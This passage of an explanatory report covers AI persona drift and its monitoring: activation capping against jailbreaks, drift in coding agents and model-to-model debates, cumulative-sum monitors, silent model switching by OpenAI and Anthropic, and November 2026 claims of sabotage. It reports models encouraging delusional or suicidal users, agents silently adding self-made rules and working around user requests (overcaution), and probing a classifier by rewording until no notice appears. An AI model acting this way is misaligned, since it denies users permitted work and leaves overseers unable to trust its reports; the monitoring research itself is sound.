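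Capping one layer wasn't enough, so the researchers capped eight neighbouring layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama. They didn't report capping results for Gemma. To choose τ, they looked at the positions of 912,000 replies, some in the ordinary character and some in others. The best setting was the 25th percentile, about the average position of an ordinary assistant reply. A floor that close to the average probably also adjusts many ordinary replies slightly, although Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, describes capping as a light touch that leaves most behaviour alone.

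Capping reduced harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% according to the paper, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. For example, a 60% reduction would lower a jailbreak's success rate from 70% to 28%.

The researchers also tested the models on instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, including the last because they suspected that capping might make the models worse at it. Overall, performance didn't suffer, and a few scores rose slightly. However, they had used these same tests and jailbreaks to choose the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds, so new tests might give somewhat less favourable results.

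They then replayed the harmful conversations with the same user messages and the cap switched on. Qwen no longer encouraged the user who believed it was conscious. Llama recognised the other user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. Because the users' messages were fixed, the replays don't show how a real person would have responded to the better answers.

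### What the cap guarantees

The cap resembles an invariant in a hybrid automaton, such as the thermostat's rule that the heating never runs above 22 degrees. The formula guarantees that the position in a capped layer is at least τ after the correction, whatever the user types, so this doesn't need testing.

However, the guarantee covers only one measured variable, while the safety limit applies to the text the model produces. In Qwen, about ten more layers process the activations after the last capped layer, and the model then draws the next token at random. The activations can also still vary along the other directions in the space. Similarly, an autopilot could keep an aircraft above its minimum speed but still let it descend too steeply.

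Using the cap to prove safety would require showing that a model never gives a harmful reply while its position is at or above τ. The jailbreak experiment disproves this, because every harmful reply that remained under the cap came from a model whose capped layers satisfied the condition. Nobody has yet found internal measurements that separate safe replies from unsafe ones as clearly as speed and angle do for a landing.

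Capping can be worthwhile even without a proof, because it removes more than half of the harmful replies to this kind of jailbreak and doesn't require the provider to detect a mode change first. But it can't replace tests of what the model writes.

### A replication in 31 languages

Lu and colleagues computed their axis in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure in Qwen for English and 30 other languages, using only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. They compared axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Their English axis had a similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so the original result doesn't depend much on the exact roles used.

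The axes for the other languages were less similar to the English one, with similarities ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Languages with less text on the web generally had less similar axes. Random variation doesn't seem to explain the Swahili result, because two separate attempts to find the Swahili axis agreed at 0.886.

The English floor doesn't suit these languages either. In all 30, Qwen's ordinary assistant replies averaged below it, so the cap would push them up even if nobody had tried to change the model's character. The model's assistant character may be weaker in those languages, which would fit earlier findings that jailbreaks work better in languages with little training text. Or the English scale may not measure the same thing there. In either case, a monitor with an English threshold could raise an alarm because a user had switched to Swahili.

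Yoo and colleagues also confirmed that the axis affects behaviour outside English. They translated a well-known jailbreak into nine languages and found that steering Qwen towards the assistant end of the axis reduced the share of clearly harmful replies from 51.1% to 22.9%. The English axis reduced harmful replies almost as well as each language's own axis.

### One direction, three models and simulated users

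A single direction leaves out much of a model's character. Lu and colleagues needed 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama to account for 70% of the variation between roles. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) studied smaller models from three families and also found that one direction wasn't enough to recover a persona. Adding directions improved recovery until there were about ten. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assistant's character may not correspond to a direction.

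Their simulated users had to keep most messages to two sentences, avoid politeness and mainly give orders, which doesn't sound much like a frightened or excited person. Fifteen turns is also very short compared with Brooks's three weeks. The researchers inspected the transcripts and got similar results with all three simulated users, but they say a study with real people is still necessary.

The three models were not among the most capable even when the study came out, and none wrote out its reasoning before answering. The method requires access to a model's activations, so only the companies that run ChatGPT and Claude could apply it to those models.

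They could also show the result to users. Anthropic and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, offer a demonstration where visitors chat with a model and see its position on the axis. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration to LLM Behavioral Drift* (2026) reports that displaying activation measurements helped users judge how a model's behaviour was drifting. The measurements covered separate traits, including flattery, toxicity and empathy, which are easier to understand than a distance from the average role.

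Such a display is a form of mode annunciation, but it would go out of date faster than a cockpit display. An autopilot usually stays in its mode until something switches it, so the label helps the pilot predict what the aircraft will do next. If an assistant's position depends mostly on the latest message, a safe reading beside the last reply is a poor guide to the next one. The provider could instead measure the position while the model is writing and check a suspicious reply before the user sees it.

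## Long coding sessions and model-to-model conversations: gradual drift or sudden switch

A monitor that checks each reply separately works best when an assistant's behaviour changes abruptly, because the first bad reply differs clearly from the one before it. If the behaviour shifts slightly with every message, each reply may look fine on its own, and the monitor has to add up small changes over many turns. Moore and colleagues' replays showed a gradual rise in delusional replies, but that result, like the Assistant Axis curves, was an average and could hide sudden switches in individual conversations. To tell gradual drift from a sudden switch, researchers have to measure the same conversation at many points.

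### Measuring drift without disturbing the session

*ContextEcho* questioned coding agents partway through their work. These agents are language models that read and edit a program's files and run commands, often for hours. A question asked during the work would become part of the agent's context and could change what it does next, so *ContextEcho* copied the context at a chosen point, asked the question in the copy and then deleted the copy.

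Their main test asks five questions about the model's own relation to coding, such as which programming language is its favourite. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that begins by explaining that an AI has no preferences gets 3, and one that simply declares a love of Python gets 0. To separate the effect of the coding work from the effect of a long context, the researchers ask the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. Then

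drift gap = (average score after filler) − (average score after the real session)

Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83.

The study tested 23 models from ten organisations on one session of 9,643 agent steps (single actions by the agent), mostly at twelve points. In 17 models the gap was at least 0.30. Neither the company that made a model nor whether the model reasons before answering predicted the size of the gap. Newer models vary just as much. In tests from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Anthropic's Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for OpenAI's GPT-6.

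On a wider set of 25 questions, the gap in six models that drifted was 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user ("Are we friends?"), about 0.4 for preferences and experiences, and only 0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?" The models' answers still identified them as AI systems, so a monitor that checked only for that would have found almost nothing. On simple factual questions, 21 of the 22 models tested showed no gap.

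Because an AI saying it likes Python is not a safety problem, the researchers also told models to output a single command with no introduction or formatting, as a program that runs the output might require. Anthropic's models broke this rule more often after the real session, and several other models obeyed it but wrote far longer replies. The same history also helped models fill in the details of their next action correctly when they continued the same task, probably because it contained the relevant file names and error messages. Clearing the context to remove drift would also remove that information.

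A model can change even when the gap is near zero. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 already scored 0.88 after filler, so it had little assistant-like caution to lose, and it scored 0.93 after the real session. On the single-command test, its typical output was still almost eight times as long after the real session as after filler.

The size and even the direction of the gap also depend on which model scores the answers. When the researchers extended the study to 57 sessions with Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the average gap ranged from −0.116 to +0.166 across five scoring models. Their scores were more consistent on which models drift more. All 23 models in the main comparison received a session that Claude had conducted, so models from other companies may partly have been copying Claude's style.

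### The change comes early

To find out when the drift begins, the researchers took closely spaced measurements near the start of the main session. These are some of the gaps they found:

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
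| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Most of these figures are uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction, so the small changes further down mean little. Sonnet 4.6 changed somewhere between steps 5 and 25, but it's unclear from the measurements whether it jumped in one step or climbed gradually over those twenty steps. Either is fast for a session of almost ten thousand steps. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already there a tenth of the way through and then shrank slightly.

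This is compatible with a common explanation of drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work that found models departing from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the system prompt makes up a shrinking share of the context. That effect should grow steadily, but the drift gap can't detect an effect of length alone, because the filler is as long as the session. A model could be losing its instructions gradually in both conditions while the gap stayed level.

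The gap isolates the effect of having real work in the context. That effect doesn't depend on the particular history, since shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the scores by about the same amount. In terms of modes, a context full of real agent work belongs to a different group from one full of filler, and a session can enter that group within its first few steps.

### Compaction and a short reminder

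Compaction, which replaces old messages with a summary, did not bring the original behaviour back. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.019. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat anything within 0.08 of zero as no meaningful change. This result is unsurprising if real work in the context causes the shift, because a summary of a coding session is still about the coding session. Microsoft's turn limit, by contrast, emptied the context completely.

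The researchers got much better results by inserting a reminder, an exchange of about 78 tokens. In it, the user tells the model that it is an AI without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then demonstrates the required command format. This raised the scores of nearly all the models they measured to close to 3. In Sonnet 5 the effect was still there 100 messages later, whereas restating the session's original goal had a weaker effect that faded.

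To see whether the wording mattered, they replaced it with an exchange of the same shape about converting kilometres to metres. The two tests gave different answers:

| Inserted text | Questions about itself (0 to 3) | Strict formats followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 | 82.1% |
| Unit conversions | 2.00 | 89.4% |
| Reminder | 2.91 | 90.2% |

The placebo worked as well as the reminder for following formats, such as producing a table with exact columns. Any recent exchange with disciplined answers seems to help. For questions about the model itself, the reminder's content added about 0.9 points.

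That second advantage may only show that the model follows a recent instruction, because the reminder tells it that it has no preferences and the test then asks about them. Opus 4.1 rose to 2.77, far above the 0.88 it had scored after filler, so the reminder gave it a manner it hadn't had before the session. The researchers therefore describe the reminder as a general reset rather than a cure for drift. They also tried steering Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis, which restored its internal position but not its answers.

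### When two models talk to each other

In a coding session, a person or a test result regularly interrupts the model. Two models left alone respond only to each other, so any tendency has more chance to build up. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 topics, including school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty, for 20 turns each. One participant received arguments in favour and the other received arguments against. Some pairs were copies of the same model, while others were different models.

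In dynamical systems, an attractor is a set of states that a system moves towards from many starting points. Ko and Geiping looked for something similar in the final replies. They converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and subtracted the average for the topic, so the remainder mostly reflected how a model argues. They counted a region as attractor-like if a model's debates with itself repeatedly ended there and other models' debates ended elsewhere.

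Each model's separation score was the average squared distance between its endings and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of its own endings. Any score above 1 was taken as a sign of separation, and the eight models compared scored from 1.50 to 4.08.

However, this score can never be below 1. The average squared distance from a point to a cloud of points equals the point's squared distance from the cloud's centre plus the cloud's own spread. The score divides this total by the spread, so the spread adds exactly 1 to every score. Subtracting that 1 leaves values between 0.50 and 0.84 for four of the eight models: Grok 4.1, Nemotron, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus. For these four, the nearest rival's endings were on average closer to the model's centre than the model's own endings were.

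Other evidence for the attractors is better, though modest. The endings grouped more by model than by topic, but only weakly (a clustering score of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). When Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with different random choices, the debates ended in similar regions. The models also separated when both participants had a neutral role, so the instruction to disagree doesn't explain the pattern.

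Ko and Geiping don't report how many conversations settled or how many turns it took, and some of their results suggest that many hadn't settled by turn 20. The debates were still moving away from their opening topics, and in five of the eight models, debates on different topics were further apart at the end than in their opening replies. They also cite a clearer case from Anthropic, which reported in 2025 that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with hardly any vocabulary.

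As the debates went on, average agreement with the previous reply rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, on a scale from −1 to 1. In one debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up exchanging compliments and barely arguing. Each compliment was a normal reply to the one before, so a monitor that compared neighbouring turns would have had little to flag.

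A conversation partner can also change a model's behaviour. When Nemotron debated a different model, its endings moved on average 59% of the way from where its debates with itself ended towards where its partner's debates with itself ended. Claude Haiku's moved only 27% of the way. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. An agent that consults another model could therefore change its behaviour without any new instruction from its user.

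### Asking a model about itself

After every turn, Ko and Geiping also asked each model how strongly it agreed with six statements about the topic. The answers sometimes didn't match the text. In Grok's debates, the two sides' writing grew more similar while their stated positions stayed far apart. A reader would conclude from the questionnaire alone that both roles had held, but might conclude from the text alone that they had merged.

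The timing of a questionnaire matters as well. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients and fill in a standard questionnaire about symptoms. Their scores hardly differed from one conversation to the next, which suggests a stable persona, but in four of the five models the scores rose within a conversation. A provider that tested its assistant only near the start of each conversation would have missed this rise.

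*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) proposes a more direct check. A simulated person fills in a personality questionnaire five times, with the items in a different order each time. It then chooses what to do in described situations and writes free-form answers, and the researchers calculate how well these choices and answers match the questionnaire. When they conflict with the self-description, a safety monitor should give them more weight, because the safety limit concerns what the assistant does.

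### A formula for sudden tipping

Some models seem to switch abruptly. A small model may write several correct sentences about the Earth's shape and then say that the Earth is flat. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) derives a formula for the number of good outputs before the first bad one.

Their explanation starts from the attention head, a component that decides how much weight each earlier part of the text gets when the model computes the next part. They represent text by vectors. *B* is the average vector of a few good phrases, *D* is the average of a few bad ones, and *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on stand for the parts of the conversation so far. A dot product such as *P*₁ · *B* measures how strongly one part favours good output. The tipping point is

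*n*\* = Σ (*Pᵢ* · *B* − *Pᵢ* · *D*) exp(*Pᵢ* · *B* / *T*) ÷ [(*B* · *D* − *B* · *B*) exp(*B* · *B* / *T*)]

rounded up to a whole number, where *T* is a scaling constant. If the result is negative, the first output is already bad.

The numerator is how much the conversation favours good output over bad, summed over its parts and weighted by the attention each part receives. The denominator is how much each new good output reduces that sum. The formula only makes sense if *B* · *D* is larger than *B* · *B*, meaning that good text pulls the model more strongly towards bad text than towards more good text. Otherwise, good output can continue indefinitely.

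Johnson and Huo illustrate the formula with two-dimensional vectors: *B* = (0.8, 0), *D* = (0.9, 0.5) and a neutral prompt *A* = (0.4, −0.3). With *T* set to 1, a conversation consisting of *A* twice has a head start of 0.303, and each good output uses up 0.152. The model tips after two good outputs. Other content *C* placed between the two prompts changes the result:

| Conversation so far | Head start | Good outputs before tipping |
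|---|---|---|
| *A*, *A* | 0.303 | 2 |
| *A*, *C*, *C*, *A* with *C* = (0.2, 0.2) | 0.021 | 1 |
| *A*, *C*, *C*, *A* with *C* = (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.507 | 4 |

The head start shrinks by the same amount with each output, but the text shows no sign of this until the head start runs out and the behaviour changes abruptly. A monitor that could measure the head start would have warning of the change before it appeared in the text.

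Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters. They excluded two cases that were too close to call and correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 15 of the remaining 16. This is easier than predicting the exact moment of tipping, and always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13 of all 18 cases, or 72%. At that success rate, guessing would get at least 15 of 16 right about 4% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not decisive. The count of bad output also included text that was merely off-topic or garbled, which small models without assistant training often produce.

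The main objection is that the formula treats the whole model as having one effective attention head. GPT-2, the main example, has twelve layers with several heads each, and other components transform the vectors in between. Huo and Johnson themselves refer to the earlier version's "massive over-simplifications" in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026). Their newer theory allows any number of layers, although the worked-out threshold still assumes one effective head per layer. It correctly separated immediate from delayed tipping in 19 of 21 cases, including some from a 12-billion-parameter model.

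That is still far from a current assistant. Johnson and Huo point out that a watchdog group found 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT responses harmful, and they argue that the pattern fits their formula. But they couldn't calculate *n*\* for ChatGPT because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's internal vectors.

### Adding up small changes

Since an assistant may jump, creep or do both, a monitor needs a rule that collects evidence over several turns. Factories have long used one called the cumulative sum to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment. Suppose a classifier gives each reply a drift score *x*, which is usually near 0 for normal replies and near 1 after a shift. The monitor starts with *S* = 0 and after each turn *t* calculates

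*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 0.5)

It raises an alarm when *S* reaches 2. Subtracting 0.5 makes normal turns lower the sum and shifted turns raise it. The "max" keeps a long run of normal turns at the start from lowering the sum so far that it delays a later alarm.

| Turn | Score *x* | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
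| 7 | 1.0 | 2.2 (alarm) |

The scores shift at turn 4 and the alarm comes at turn 7. The sum also indicates where the change began, because *S* was last at zero on turn 3. A provider could use this to return the conversation to an earlier point.

The choice of 0.5 has a statistical justification. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 before the shift and 1 after it, then *x* − 0.5 is the logarithm of how many times more likely a score *x* is after the shift than before. The monitor therefore adds up evidence in a way consistent with probability theory.

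With scores that noisy, though, an alarm level of 2 would produce a false alarm about every 39 turns. If the level were raised to 5, false alarms would come roughly every 940 turns, but the monitor would take about ten turns to detect a real shift instead of four.

Slow drift delays the alarm because the sum doesn't begin to grow until the score exceeds the amount subtracted. Lowering that amount to 0.25 helps in some cases. These are the results without any noise:

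| How the score changes from 0 | Alarm when subtracting 0.5 | Alarm when subtracting 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 1 | turn 4 | turn 3 |
| Rises by 0.1 per turn | turn 11 | turn 9 |
| Rises by 0.02 per turn | turn 39 | turn 27 |
| Jumps to 0.4 and stays there | never | turn 14 |
| Jumps to 1 for two turns, then returns to 0 | never | never |

In the third row, the score rises for 25 turns before it affects the standard monitor. A score that rose by 0.04 per 100 messages would need 1,250 messages to reach the same level. Subtracting less also makes the monitor more sensitive to noise, and with the noisy scores described above it would raise a false alarm about every 18 turns.

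Brief episodes like the one in the last row are common in at least one kind of assistant. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports on 449 conversations between voice assistants and older adults. The researchers labelled 455 of 4,338 assistant turns as drift, in 214 separate episodes averaging about two turns each. In most types of session, drift was rare at first and most frequent in the later middle. A cumulative sum with these settings would miss a typical episode. If two bad replies can do serious harm, the provider has to check each reply before the user receives it, and can also use the sum to catch slower changes.

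The provider also has to measure the monitor's normal score in separate conversations with a fresh context, and measure it again whenever it changes the model. The first few replies of each conversation are not a reliable baseline, because Sonnet 4.5 had already shifted at the first step of the coding session. A monitor calibrated on those replies would treat the shifted behaviour as normal and never raise an alarm, however long the session lasted.

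## Model switches and limits that users were not told about

Researchers have to infer drift from measurements, but when a provider moves a conversation to a different model, its own software makes the switch and can record it exactly. A one-line notice on the screen would be enough to tell the user, but OpenAI omitted it in September 2025, and Anthropic omitted it for one kind of request in June 2026.

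### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that some of their messages were going to a different model from the one they had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained why in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. OpenAI was testing a router, a program that chooses which model answers each message. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the router could send the message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. It decided one message at a time, so the next message could go back to the model the user had selected.

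The screen showed no notice of a switch. Turley said that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked", but asking is a poor substitute for a label because the user first has to suspect a switch. The router also picks a model for each new message, including the question, so the model that answers may not be the one that wrote the suspicious reply. The Decoder describes one user's technical review, which found that questions about the model's persona or awareness also triggered a switch, so asking the assistant what it was might have caused one.

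The same review found that harmless personal messages often went to a stricter model, which users identified as "gpt-5-chat-safety". OpenAI had first presented the routing as a safeguard for "acute distress", but Turley said it also applied to much more ordinary conversations. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying users could not turn it off. One called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater".

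OpenAI had a good reason to switch distressed users away from GPT-4o, which showed delusional behaviour three times as often as a later version of GPT-5 in the replays by Moore and colleagues. The switch could protect these users, but a router that decides message by message might give someone one careful reply and then, if their next message sounds calmer, return them to the model that had been encouraging them.

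Without a label naming the model that replied, users who got an oddly cautious answer couldn't tell whether their usual model had changed, they had phrased something badly, or a different model had answered. A label wouldn't have satisfied users who objected to the switch itself. It might also upset someone who has just confided in the assistant, though a neutral line such as "GPT-5 wrote this reply" would reduce that risk.

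OpenAI has since built more of the protection into its default models, through the October 2025 update and the 2026 training on gradual warning signs described earlier. If the default model handles distress well, switching to another model is less necessary.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking, but has extra safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the launch announcement, which listed three areas covered by Anthropic's classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). If a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and Anthropic promised to tell the user every time. More than 95% of sessions involved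 no switch to Opus 4.8.

According to Anthropic's description, quoted by Constellation Research, users see a notice that the model has switched and a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it. The model menu then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back, so someone who misses the notice can still find out which model is active.

Anthropic also published a system card, a 319-page safety document. On page 13 it described safeguards that the launch announcement had left out. They concerned "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Willison (2026) preserved the original wording: "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective by methods such as these:

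- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors push the model's activations in a chosen direction, as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones that a provider can attach to the model for certain requests.

In the notation (*m*, *c*) from the first section, prompt modification changes the context *c*, while steering and fine-tuning change the model *m*. Users would see the name "Claude Fable 5" in all three cases.

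Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These small figures imply a large effect on a few customers. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would be weakening its responses to 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, the share would be 3%.

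Anthropic had documented that the mode existed, which Boeing had not done with MCAS. But a researcher who had read page 13 still couldn't tell which requests would trigger the mode, or whether it had weakened a disappointing answer. Anthropic itself had to run tests to find out what the modifications did. According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model, but the launched version did not increase the signs of apparent distress.

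### The reversal

Criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several prominent critics. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it strengthened the case that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

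Other critics focused on the secrecy. Lambert wrote on his site Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". Elie Bakouch, who trains models at the startup Prime Intellect, described the method as lying to the user, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*.

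Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the release. It apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Requests about frontier model development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like other flagged requests, and programs that call the model directly would receive a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic kept the restriction, so its reversal addressed the complaint about secrecy but not the one about competition. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's reasons for the restriction: its terms of service prohibit using Claude to build competing models, and it doesn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their AI chips. The system card gives a third reason, that faster AI development elsewhere could produce equally powerful models with weaker safeguards.

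### Narrow and invisible, or broad and visible

Anthropic explained why it originally chose invisible safeguards in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," it wrote, and making them robust takes time. It said invisible safeguards could cover a narrower range of requests, so it could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

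Notifying users whenever a classifier catches a request can help attackers get past it. If one rewording in fifty gets a forbidden request through, an attacker's program can keep rewording until no notice appears, which takes about fifty attempts on average. To stop this, the provider has to flag a wider range of requests, including many innocent ones. Without notices, the attacker has to judge the quality of every answer, which may mean running the code it contains. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay that criticises the policy, accepts this argument and points to an existing attack that improves its prompts by checking whether the classifier flagged the last attempt.

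Readers of the essay disagreed about how well the secrecy would work. One expected a state laboratory to learn to recognise weakened answers within hours. Another replied that this is hard for someone who has never seen the model's full-strength answers to such questions. The essay also asks why Anthropic didn't use the invisible method against cyberattacks and biological weapons if it resists attackers better. Anthropic's statement doesn't answer this directly, though its emphasis on speed suggests the visible classifier for model development wasn't ready.

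The first argument against invisible safeguards is that innocent users don't know their answers have been weakened, so they can't reword the request, choose another model or complain, as they could if they saw a notice. According to the essay, such complaints made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more accurate. Outsiders also couldn't check Anthropic's claim of very few false positives, because they didn't know when one had occurred.

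The number of false positives also matters less than the total harm they cause. Suppose a visible safeguard wrongly flags a hundred requests for every response that an invisible safeguard wrongly weakens. If users lose two minutes to each visible mistake, they lose 200 minutes in total. If the invisible mistake leads a researcher to spend two working days looking for a nonexistent bug, the researcher loses 960 minutes.

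Secrecy also harms users whose requests are never weakened, because they can't tell that they are unaffected. The essay's author asked friends who work on AI safety whether the policy would affect their research. Almost none of them could tell, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. Anthropic disclosed the policy without showing when it applied, which alerted determined attackers to look for weakened answers and gave honest users a reason to doubt every answer. Hiding the policy completely would have prevented that doubt only until someone leaked it.

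Visible safeguards did produce the false positives Anthropic had predicted. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" moved a journalist's conversation to Opus 4.8 the day after the release. The same question got a normal answer a day later. By September 2026, Anthropic listed the classifier for frontier model development among its classifiers with the lowest false-positive rates. It gives no figure, but the broad filter it had wanted to avoid seems to have been partly a temporary problem.

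### How a silent switch changes a test score

Academic researchers worried that they could no longer measure Fable 5 properly. Suppose a model scores 90 on a test, but the provider silently passes 5% of the questions to a weaker model that scores 60. The evaluator measures

0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 60 = 88.5

A drop from 90 to 88.5 is easy to miss, because chance alone often moves a score by a point on a test with 1,000 questions. But the drop would put the model behind a competitor that scores 89. The evaluator can't work out the two models' scores from 88.5 alone, because a single model that scores 88.5 on every kind of question would give the same result. If a label identifies the model behind each answer, the evaluator can report both scores, 90 and 60, and the share of questions each model answered.

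The error grows when the test covers the restricted subject. If all the questions are about training large models and the provider switches models for every one, the measured score is 60. An evaluator testing whether the model could speed up AI development would then underestimate the abilities of the model the provider keeps for itself.

Anthropic's own results for Terminal-Bench, a test of practical programming tasks, show that the simple average can also be wrong. Mythos 5 scored 88.0, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7, and Fable 5, with its safeguards on, scored 84.3. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard interrupted the work and Opus 4.8 finished it. If those attempts had been typical, Fable 5 should have scored about

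0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9

The actual score was 2.6 points lower. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, or Opus may have done worse when taking over work that another model had begun. The gap could also be due to chance, since the scores for Mythos and Opus each rest on only 445 attempts. Readers can at least ask why the score was lower because Anthropic published the fallback rate; if the switch had been silent, they would have seen only the score of 84.3.

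### The accusations of November 2026

Five months later, on 24 November, the startup founder Pietro Schirano accused Claude of trying to "sabotage the work at every stage" whenever he used it for AI research. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that Schirano built a tool to send such work to OpenAI's and Google's models instead. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, wrote that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) describes another developer, who compared a model that Claude had trained for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini had trained for only 4,000. He also had Gemini inspect his other projects, and it reported "active decisions" to slow down his tools.

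Anthropic announced one limit when it released Claude Fable 5.2, saying that it had held back certain research skills during training. In areas such as optimising the low-level programs that run on AI chips, the model performs at about the level of the older Opus 5.5. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes Anthropic's assurance that it doesn't alter related skills, such as ordinary machine-learning research, while serving the model to users.

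Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, denied the accusations, writing that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." He thought some of the reports showed what Anthropic calls overcaution, in which Claude becomes "overly attached to rules it makes for itself" during long tasks. According to KIberblick's summary, he added that Opus 5.5 does this too, although it lacks Fable 5.2's training limit, and that the problem isn't specific to machine learning.

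Overcaution would also be a hidden mode. Suppose an agent decides in its first hour never to change a certain file and writes this in its notes. In the sixth hour, the user asks for a change that requires editing the file, and the agent finds a way to avoid editing it without telling the user. The user could find the rule in the context, but few people read six hours of an agent's notes. Arbus recommended asking Claude to review its own rules and remove them.

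Breunig suspects a more general cause. AI companies train agents to make decisions without constantly asking, and a user who dislikes an unannounced decision may mistake it for sabotage. During his own experiments, Claude sometimes responded to a casual remark by changing many settings before the next run without telling him. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed this. He has had similar trouble with models from other companies.

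### Why a transcript can't settle the dispute

A line of bad code looks the same whatever caused it. To find the cause, an investigator needs evidence from outside the conversation or from repeated runs:

| Possible cause | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The provider weakens certain answers while serving them | the provider's server records |
| Training limited the skill | many comparisons with other models on matched tasks |
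| The agent is following a rule it made earlier | the agent's full notes, and a rerun without the rule |
| The agent made an ordinary mistake | a similar error rate on unrelated tasks of equal difficulty |

The public evidence in November consisted mostly of screenshots and personal accounts. Breunig had seen no complete records or experiments that others could repeat. The comparison between Claude and Gemini may have involved different settings, and an inspector that already suspects sabotage will find decisions that fit that suspicion. People whose projects went well had no reason to post about them.

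A better test would give Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and a competitor's model many AI research tasks and equally difficult tasks in other fields. The graders wouldn't know which model did the work. If only Fable 5.2 fell behind on AI research, the announced training limit could explain it. If Opus 5.5 also fell behind specifically on AI research, Anthropic would have more to explain. But neither result would prove intent or show what happened in Schirano's sessions.

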